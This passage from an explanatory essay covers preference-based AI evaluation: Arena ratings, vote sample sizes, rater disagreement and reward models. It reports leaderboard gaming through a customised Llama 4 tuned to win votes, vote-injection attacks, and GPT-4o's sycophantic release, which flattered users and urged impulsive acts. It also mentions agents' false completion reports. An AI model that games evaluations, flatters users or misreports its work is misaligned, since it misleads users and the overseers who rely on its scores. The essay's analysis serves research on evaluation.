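Arena rates models by fitting all the votes at once with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to turn comparisons into rewards in RLHF. Beating a strong model then raises a rating more than beating a weak one, whereas averaging wins would make a model that had faced weak opponents look too good. The formula can also predict how two models that have never met would do against each other, if they have faced the same opponents. That prediction assumes that preferences follow a single order. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to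 A, no set of ratings can represent those preferences.

As with rewards, only the gaps between ratings mean anything. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes how the operators rescale the results to fall in the range of chess ratings. The chess formula, which RTS Arena uses for models that play strategy games, turns a gap into an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

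Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November ranking with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second-place model and 34 more than the fifteenth. By the formula, it should win 51% of its comparisons with the second and 55% with the fifteenth, if a tie counts as half a win. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model, was 222 points behind the leader and should still win about 22% of their comparisons. So people can prefer the top-ranked model's answers to those of a dozen others only slightly more than half the time.

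### The case for live voting

The best argument for Arena is that many of the things people ask chatbots to do, such as writing a wedding toast, don't have an answer key as a mathematics test does. If the purpose of a toast is to please the person who asked for it, that person's preference is close to what an evaluator wants to measure.

The requests also come from users, whereas the writer of a fixed test has to guess what people will ask. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) presents the site's stream of fresh prompts as a better reflection of real use. Finally, the test keeps changing, so models can't have memorised the new questions. LMArena (2025) points out that models train on most of the text available on the internet, which may include the questions and answers of any published test.

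Even Arena's critics accept much of this. It justifies the claim that Arena's visitors prefer one model's answers for the things they ask about. Extending the claim to other people and requests requires a further argument, because patients leaving hospital may want different things from people who visit a website to compare chatbots. Arena describes the text ranking as showing which model is best at "everyday chat". When it introduced a separate ranking for expert-level requests in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

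New prompts protect less well against training for the voters' taste, because a model trained to give the cheerful, well-organised answers that voters like can also give them to questions that were not in its training.

### How many votes a comparison needs

Suppose that people really do prefer one model to another, but only 56% of the time. A small study could easily miss this. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of votes needed:

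n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the true win rate minus one half, and n counts only decisive votes, leaving out ties. With that many votes, a study has a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. (The 90% is the study's power.)

The rule follows from how much a win rate varies by chance. When two models are close, the standard error of the observed win rate over n comparisons is about 0.5/√n. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For 90% of studies to reach significance, the true win rate has to be 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 3.24 from 50%. Setting δ, the true win rate's distance from 50%, equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives 2.63/δ².

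Because δ is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of votes:

| True win rate | Approximate rating gap | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 66 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 |
| 56% | 42 | 731 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 14 | 6,575 |
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 |

The last row is roughly the difference between first and second place in November. (The match with Arena's ratings is approximate, since Arena counts ties and Lee doesn't.) Arena's ratings also use votes against other models, so separating the two takes fewer direct comparisons than the table suggests. The leaders are still hard to separate. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings, listed the top two models in early September at 1,507 ± 5 points (27,189 votes) and 1,505 ± 4 points (72,099 votes).

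Lee also looked at 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 decisive votes on Arena. In the median pair, one model won 82% of the time, so 26 votes would have been enough. But six pairs were within 10 percentage points of an even split, and these typically needed about 500 votes. Lee thinks pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes, in which case close contests may be more common than this sample suggests.

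An inconclusive comparison therefore doesn't show that two models are equal. If the true win rate is 52%, a study with 500 votes has only about a one in seven chance of finding a significant difference. When a study doesn't find one, a careless reader might conclude that the new model is as good as the old one, or that a cheaper model is as good as an expensive one.

To show that two models are about equally popular, an evaluator first decides how large a difference would matter, then collects enough votes to rule out a difference that large. If 100 votes split 50 to 50, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so voters could still substantially prefer either model. With 10,000 votes split evenly, it runs from about 49% to 51%.

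Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate δ and find out whether a full study is affordable. This is sensible, but the estimate will be rough. A pilot of 50 votes has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, so an observed win rate of 56% is compatible with a true rate of 50%, in which case there would be no preference for a larger study to detect.

Choosing the prompts carefully can help more than collecting extra votes. Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, a test with fixed prompts and written criteria, and found that preferences between the same two models varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. However, MT-Bench covers fewer of the things people ask for.

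### Private testing and selective reporting

All of this assumes that the published score is an ordinary measurement of the model, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some scores were not. They studied 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that companies could enter several unnamed versions of a forthcoming model, see how each scored and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

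Choosing the highest of several scores favours luck as well as quality, just as keeping the highest-scoring of 100 letters favours those the reward model overrates. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

In a point-by-point reply, Arena objected that both scores had error margins of about 20 points, so the result was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores will benefit from the noise.

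Arena has the better case on how much a company can gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the team had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. The advantage then shrinks as the released model receives new votes.

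An eleven-point difference changes a model's win rate by less than two percentage points, but it would have been enough to move November's third-placed model to second.

Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a model designed to win votes. The Llama 4 model that Meta put on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement by the leaderboard's operators (quoted in Willison, 2025), and not the version Meta released for download. The customised version came ninth in a sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the November 2026 ranking, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 161st and the released version of Llama 4 Maverick was 260th. Part of that difference may come from formatting, which the sample ranking didn't correct for, but anyone who chose the released model based on the customised one's score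 would have been misled.

Arena defends private testing on the grounds that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. That defence works if "best" means the model that Arena's visitors like most. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first answer did not address cherry-picking. He argued that if companies can enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but one, the site rewards them for gaming it and the public loses useful information about the rest.

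Companies also learn from the conversations. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. They then trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure any model's Arena rating. That is true, but Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard scores have tracked Arena's very closely. If companies were training models to do well on Arena, one would also expect those models to improve on Arena-style questions and on little else.

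Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks.

Arena has changed some of its rules since then. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough new votes. But companies can still test several versions and receive the results in private, then withdraw any they don't want to release. A hospital therefore can't tell from the public ranking whether a model was its maker's only attempt or the best of thirty.

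### Votes that decide the ranking

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested how much a few votes among millions can matter by looking for the smallest set whose removal would change the order at the top of the ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models. A weak model's unexpected win over the leader, for example, moves the ratings more than an expected win. They then removed the most influential votes, recalculated the ratings in full and checked whether the order had changed.

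In one analysis of Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model ranked first. That is one or two votes in a dataset of 50,000, which is about the size of one dataset in the analysis. The method for finding such votes can miss sets that would change the order, but recalculating the ranking without the votes confirmed every change that was reported.

This is a worst case, since removing the same number of votes at random would rarely make a difference. The result mainly reflects how close the leaders are, because a few votes can reverse a very small gap. It doesn't mean that the other 99.997% of votes are worthless. The ranking from MT-Bench was much less sensitive to removing votes, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert raters and carefully written prompts. Replacing people with AI judges made no consistent difference.

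Readers of a ranking should treat the top models as a group. If two votes would change which of two models a hospital chooses, the ranking gives it almost no reason to prefer one to the other. The hospital should decide on other grounds, such as cost or how well each model handles the hospital's own letters.

Someone could also manipulate the ranking by adding votes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a few hundred injected votes changed the top of the ranking, and in which attackers learned to recognise a model from its answers. Hiding the models' names offers little protection against voters who can do this.

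The operators have several defences. In 2025 LMArena listed bot detection and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. Arena now also removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns and discards conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity. Such conversations had accounted for less than 4% of votes. These filters probably stop careless attacks, but a visitor who recognises a model by its writing style doesn't have to ask for its name, and a patient attacker can vote normally most of the time to avoid detection.

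### Length and formatting

Honest voters can also be swayed by things other than the quality of an answer, the best-known being length and formatting. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction called style control, which adjusts for an answer's length and its number of headings, bold passages and list items (LMSYS, 2024).

Style control adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form, the formula becomes

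log-odds that A wins = rating of A − rating of B + β × (style of A − style of B)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. The fitting procedure estimates β, the effect of style, from the same votes as the ratings. Suppose it finds that writing twice as much is worth 30 points. A model that always writes twice as much as its opponents would then lose the 30 points that its ratings had owed to length.

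Arena has since used the same method for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier answers in the chat came from the same maker. It added a term to the formula for each bias.

These corrections make the ratings more informative, but they can't cleanly separate style from substance. A discharge letter may be longer because it lists the symptoms that mean the patient should return to hospital, and a correction for length would take away some of the credit for that list. Numbered steps may also make instructions easier to follow. The four features also leave out a warm tone, confident wording and sycophancy, any of which might win votes. The right correction depends on the task too. In August 2025 the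 operators noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, and returned the search leaderboard to uncorrected ratings while they investigated.

### What a win rate cannot reveal

Suppose the voters are honest, there are plenty of them, nobody has selected the results, and style has no undue effect. People compare two medical assistants, A and B, and A wins 70% of the time, a lead of 147 rating points. But A gives dangerous advice once in 500 conversations, and B once in 5,000.

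In 10,000 comparisons, A will give dangerous advice about 20 times and B about twice. In the best case, voters always recognise dangerous advice and vote against it. If A then wins 70% of the other comparisons, its overall win rate will be 69.87%. If the two failure rates were swapped, making A the safer assistant, its win rate would be 70.05%.

The two results differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, and with 10,000 votes the standard error is nearly half a point. Collecting more votes would not solve the problem, because the win rate combines how much people like the usual answers with how often something goes wrong, and neither can be recovered from the win rate alone. A win rate of 69.87% could mean that A is dangerous once in 500 conversations, or that it is perfectly safe and its ordinary answers are very slightly less popular.

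Real voters would also fail to notice some dangerous answers. A patient who is wrongly told that two medicines are safe to take together may have no reason to doubt it, and may prefer that answer to a more cautious one. The dangerous answer would then raise A's win rate.

A vote doesn't record how strong a preference is, so a dull explanation of a blood test and advice that could kill someone each count as one loss for A. If a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and each has one conversation, about 40 of those conversations would be dangerous with A and about four with B. Many patients would presumably accept less pleasant wording to avoid the 36 additional dangerous conversations, but the voters were never asked about that trade.

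Failures are even harder to see when a leaderboard excludes them. Pax Historia, a history game that runs on language models, leaves out comparisons in which a model returns a blank or unusable response. Its operators point out that a model could crash half the time and still rank well, so they track reliability separately. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, also measures some failures directly. It uses records of AI agents at work to track problems such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

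The conversations behind the votes on the two medical assistants may well contain the evidence that the win rate lacks. Someone qualified would have to read them, decide which answers were dangerous, and count the dangerous ones for each assistant.

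## Disagreement among raters

A hospital could ask three doctors to count the dangerous answers in a batch of conversations. The doctors would probably disagree about some answers. The hospital could then take a majority vote, average their scores or ask them to discuss the answers, and the right choice depends on why they disagree.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters can agree on a high percentage of cases by chance alone, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 letters. Both pass 79, both mark one as unsafe, and each marks 10 more that the other passes, so they agree on 80. If each had marked 11 letters at random, they would also have agreed on about 80 (0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.804), so their kappa is −0.02. They agreed on only one of the 21 letters that either of them marked as unsafe. If each had instead marked half of the letters as unsafe, 80%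 agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 AI judges, reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, and it can treat a 2 against a 5 as a worse mismatch than a 4 against a 5:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

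Alpha has the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. By a common rule, data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

For scores on a scale, researchers also use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = variation between outputs / (variation between outputs + variation between raters + leftover variation)

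Under a common guideline, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent. But an ICC can also be low because the outputs hardly differ. If doctors rate a set of letters that are all good, small differences between the doctors will account for most of the variation in the ratings.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained specialists in mental health agree more with one another than ordinary users do. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it, and collected an answer to each from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them. This produced 1,080 annotations, each with eight scores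 from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists had a detailed written rubric and had practised using it together for 90 minutes.

| What they scored | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
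| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Agreement between individual psychiatrists was poor on every scale, and both harm scales were among the three worst. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about dangerous topics. Their scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.598 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The paper describes disagreement as worst on suicide and self-harm, although it was marginally higher on hallucinations, at 0.602. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but the gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant.

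In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of what a good answer does. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone and was lenient if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C put cultural context first and gave the lowest scores overall.

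The clearest case is the boundaries scale, which rates how well an answer conveys the AI's limits. C gave a high score only if the answer said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. C applied a consistent rule, so asking C to be more careful would not have changed the scores.

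The evidence for different philosophies is weaker on the other scales. The psychiatrists explained their scores after giving them. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would have been. Jafari and colleagues describe the harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so C's high harm scores are hard to interpret.

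Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof because three raters are enough to show that qualified, well-prepared people can disagree this much about the safety of AI answers. The study can't establish how much psychiatrists in general disagree, or how common each philosophy is, because each philosophy had only one representative and all three raters had trained in the United States.

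A larger panel would make the average more repeatable. If other psychiatrists vary as these three did, averaging about 32 of them would raise the ICC of the boundaries score to 0.75. But an average of 3 might still describe a response that is fine by A's standard and inadequate by C's, and a hospital would still have to choose between the standards.

### Who is on the panel

The makeup of a panel can also affect its verdict. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited raters to balance age and ethnic groups, then removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

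Most safety datasets have three to five raters per item, so the label for a contested conversation depends partly on which raters happened to be chosen. If 30% of people consider a conversation unsafe, a random panel of three will have an unsafe majority about 22% of the time. Whether the published label is "safe" or "unsafe", it would not show that people disagree.

Agreement also differed between groups in DICES, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. By a standard reliability measure, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By two measures of how strongly a group's votes cluster on one answer, White raters agreed most. Researchers who claim that one group is more consistent than another therefore need to say which measure they used.

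Other studies have found differences in the verdicts themselves. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters scored how harmful AI-generated images were to them personally and to others. Most gave higher scores for harm to others, but the gap among Black raters was nearly a third of the gap among White raters. It isn't clear whether the groups had different "others" in mind or made different assumptions about the same people. If the only question on a rating form is "Is this harmful?", each rater has to decide whose harm counts.

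These group averages don't predict what a given person will say, and adding one member of each group to a small panel won't represent anyone well. But the averages give a hospital a reason to check whether the patients most exposed to a risk are among those judging it.

### What discussion and filtering leave out

Discussion is an obvious way to reduce disagreement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it on the quality of proposals for AI safety research, a subject where opinions differ widely. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers assigned to each group of proposals. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team measured agreement between researchers from different pairs, so two people couldn't raise it just by persuading each other.

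Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, about the rate expected by chance. When researchers reported strong confidence in their judgments, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so the 9-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment supports combining discussion with a confidence filter, but it doesn't establish how much the discussion contributed.

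The team then kept only pairs in which the confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that experienced researchers agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

The 77% agreement rate describes cases that the team selected for being clear. This selection is useful for a test of AI models, which needs answers that people can defend. Among proposals written for the same question, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% and cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. The filters mostly discard close calls and cases where the researchers were unsure. If a hospital discarded every letter its doctors were unsure about, the doctors would largely agree about the rest, but patients would still receive letters like the discarded ones.

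### Error, values and preferences made on the spot

Recordings of the TASTE discussions give some idea of why people disagree. An AI model sorted the disagreements by cause. About a third came from misreadings, unclear text or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

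Discussion, clearer text or more raters can reduce errors from misreading. Differences in values can remain after all of these, as they did between psychiatrists A and C, so someone has to decide which standard applies and state it. Disagreements about facts can also remain, but an experiment might settle them later.

Raters may also have had no preference until someone asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common in the data behind RLHF. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion from whatever the wording brought to mind. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the chatbot, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a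 differently worded request for the same thing at 0.

The team looked at 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which the same person had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave the person nothing to have a preference about. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot and may form differently next time. These cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset focused on contested judgments of harm, people scored equivalent requests within 15 points of each other 71% of the time.

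Non-attitudes are answers from raters who have no real opinion on the question. Averaging more of them gives a more precise estimate, but the average still doesn't measure a real opinion. A developer can look for non-attitudes by repeating some items, rewording others and changing the order of the answer options, and can then drop them or ask a better question.

In PluriHarms, however, discarding inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, because those raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others. Part of that link may be mechanical, since a rater who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces better models.

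Repeating questions won't reveal that raters understand a word differently, because one person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this ambiguity in the three goals that many developers have adopted for RLHF. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper whose researchers "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Those researchers wanted to test a training method, and leaving the words open does allow for a range of ordinary meanings. However, a higher helpfulness score then doesn't show which kind of help improved.

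The goals also conflict. An assistant that refuses to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, that is, stop a program, may look harmless but doesn't help the user. And a rater who picks the less harmful of two answers may still be picking a harmful one. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude that RLHF is deeply insufficient for safety unless it is part of a wider effort that covers institutions and the setting in which people use a system. The vagueness of the goals undermines any safety claim that rests on a harmlessness score without a definition of harm, though it doesn't prove their conclusion by itself.

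### How training counts the votes

A reward model usually receives the request and the answers but no information about who preferred which answer or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It proves that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each answer by its average win rate against the others.

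Suppose a hospital compares a short letter, the same letter with a warning that common painkillers can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners, and a long letter with that warning. Patients who don't take blood thinners prefer them in that order. Patients who do take them like the short letter with the warning best, then the long letter, then the short one without the warning. The average win rates depend on how many patients are in each group:

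| Letter | 20% take blood thinners | 40% take them | 40% take them, and the others misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Short with warning | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Long with warning | 10% | 20% | 50% |

In the first case the short letter wins, and training favours leaving the warning out. If that makes the letter 1 point better for the 80% of patients who don't take blood thinners but 20 points worse for the 20% who do, the average score falls by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. The votes would be the same if leaving out the warning hardly hurt anyone, because they don't record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

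In the second case, the short letter with the warning wins, although 60% of patients still prefer the short letter without it. The winner benefits from being compared with the long letter, which every patient likes less. Whether training protects the minority can therefore depend on which other letters the developer happened to include. In the last column, patients who don't take blood thinners falsely rank the long letter above the short one with the warning. This returns the short letter without the warning to first place, so raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

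None of this matters much if people disagree only by making random errors. Under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when those errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which can help when a small group makes extreme demands but is dangerous when that group has the most to lose, as patients on blood thinners do.

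### Keeping disagreement in the data

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on data in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labels showing the reward model which criterion applied. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

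The improvement came from the cautious rule, because the same reward model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when the team used its average scores. Someone still has to decide how cautious to be, and a very cautious rule could let any group that dislikes an answer veto it. The team tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating, and that each score stay linked to that approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for a general chatbot, because it may be unclear whether a user is curious or in danger. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending contested answers to a person for review, which would be sensible for a hospital but adds work. If doctors disagreed about 5% of 20,000 letters a year,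 someone would have to review 1,000 of them.

Collecting enough ratings to reveal disagreement among raters is expensive. The 104 raters in DICES made 36,400 overall judgments of 350 conversations, while a panel of three would have made 1,050. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items as a cheaper check, though they don't know how small that share can be.

### AI graders

Many developers now grade with an AI model and validate it against a sample of human judgments. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used an AI judge to assess 48,540 simulated conversations for behaviours that help or harm users. When outside experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so the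 judge did much better than guessing.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that experts often disagreed. They gave 297 ratings on 18 measures of behaviour. Alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 across the measures, below the common threshold of 0.67. If two experts call an answer acceptable and a third calls it harmful, a judge that sides with the two counts as correct, and the score does not reflect the third expert's objection.

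The AI judge is also fairly consistent with itself, giving the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of conversations. This makes its scores more repeatable, but psychiatrist C was consistent too. A judge that has learned the majority's standard will apply that standard, including any mistakes in it, to tens of thousands of conversations.

Agreement with the people who validated an AI grader can show that it is a reasonable substitute for them, but not that it is better, because every disagreement counts against the grader even when the grader is right. A developer can avoid this limit by validating the grader against an independent answer, where one exists. For example, the developer could plant wrong doses in a set of test hospital letters and count how many the grader finds.

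## When people approve of answers that are wrong or harmful

A hospital that plants wrong doses in test letters can use them to check both its AI grader and its human raters, who will probably approve some of the faulty letters. Suppose a patient approves a letter that wrongly says a glass of wine with the new tablets is fine. The patient may have had no way of knowing this was wrong, or may have half suspected it and liked the letter anyway. The hospital can find out which by showing the patient the pharmacist's warning and asking for a new rating. If the rating drops, the patient lacked information, and a better-informed rater would have caught the mistake. If it doesn't, more information won't help, and the hospital needs to ask a different question or a different person.

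Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. People approve of sycophantic answers mostly because they like them, and a rater could often have noticed their faults.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT after users in a trial had liked it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

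The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are prepared tests of things like mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release test for it. It weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and decided to launch.

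The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem that signal caused.

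The A/B test was weak evidence whatever the cause, because it measured approval partly through the same clicks that OpenAI had just added to training. There were fewer expert testers and their complaint was vague, but they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, so they were less likely to share any preference users had for flattery.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The volunteers may not help much with sycophancy, since they may like the same things as the users in the A/B test. Blocking every update that makes testers uneasy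 might also delay a lot of good ones. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt that something was off about an update that turned out to be fine.

### What ratings reward

Well before this, in 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy in five AI assistants. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they looked for answers that matched users' views, gave way to users' claims about facts or repeated users' errors. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that they also found that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. Researchers dispute whether models' sycophancy comes from these preferences, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) shows. For someone using ratings as evidence, though, the origin of sycophancy matters less than whether raters mark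 it down.

Naveed and Fain tested this by comparing four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful. Two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. The researchers first measured accuracy on ordinary questions and on a separate set where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong or different answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

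| Version | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct after pushback | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

(The two accuracy columns use different questions, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

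A developer who chose among these versions by satisfaction ratings would reject the one that was best at keeping its correct answers. The ratings also did not distinguish between the other three. People rated the strongly sycophantic version, which abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure, about as highly as the version with no special instructions.

People rated the models after discussing opinions and never saw the factual tests, so the experiment doesn't show that they prefer wrong answers. It also doesn't show whether they disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, so the choice of version may not matter much for a task like that.

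### Sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. Their 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the published version added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

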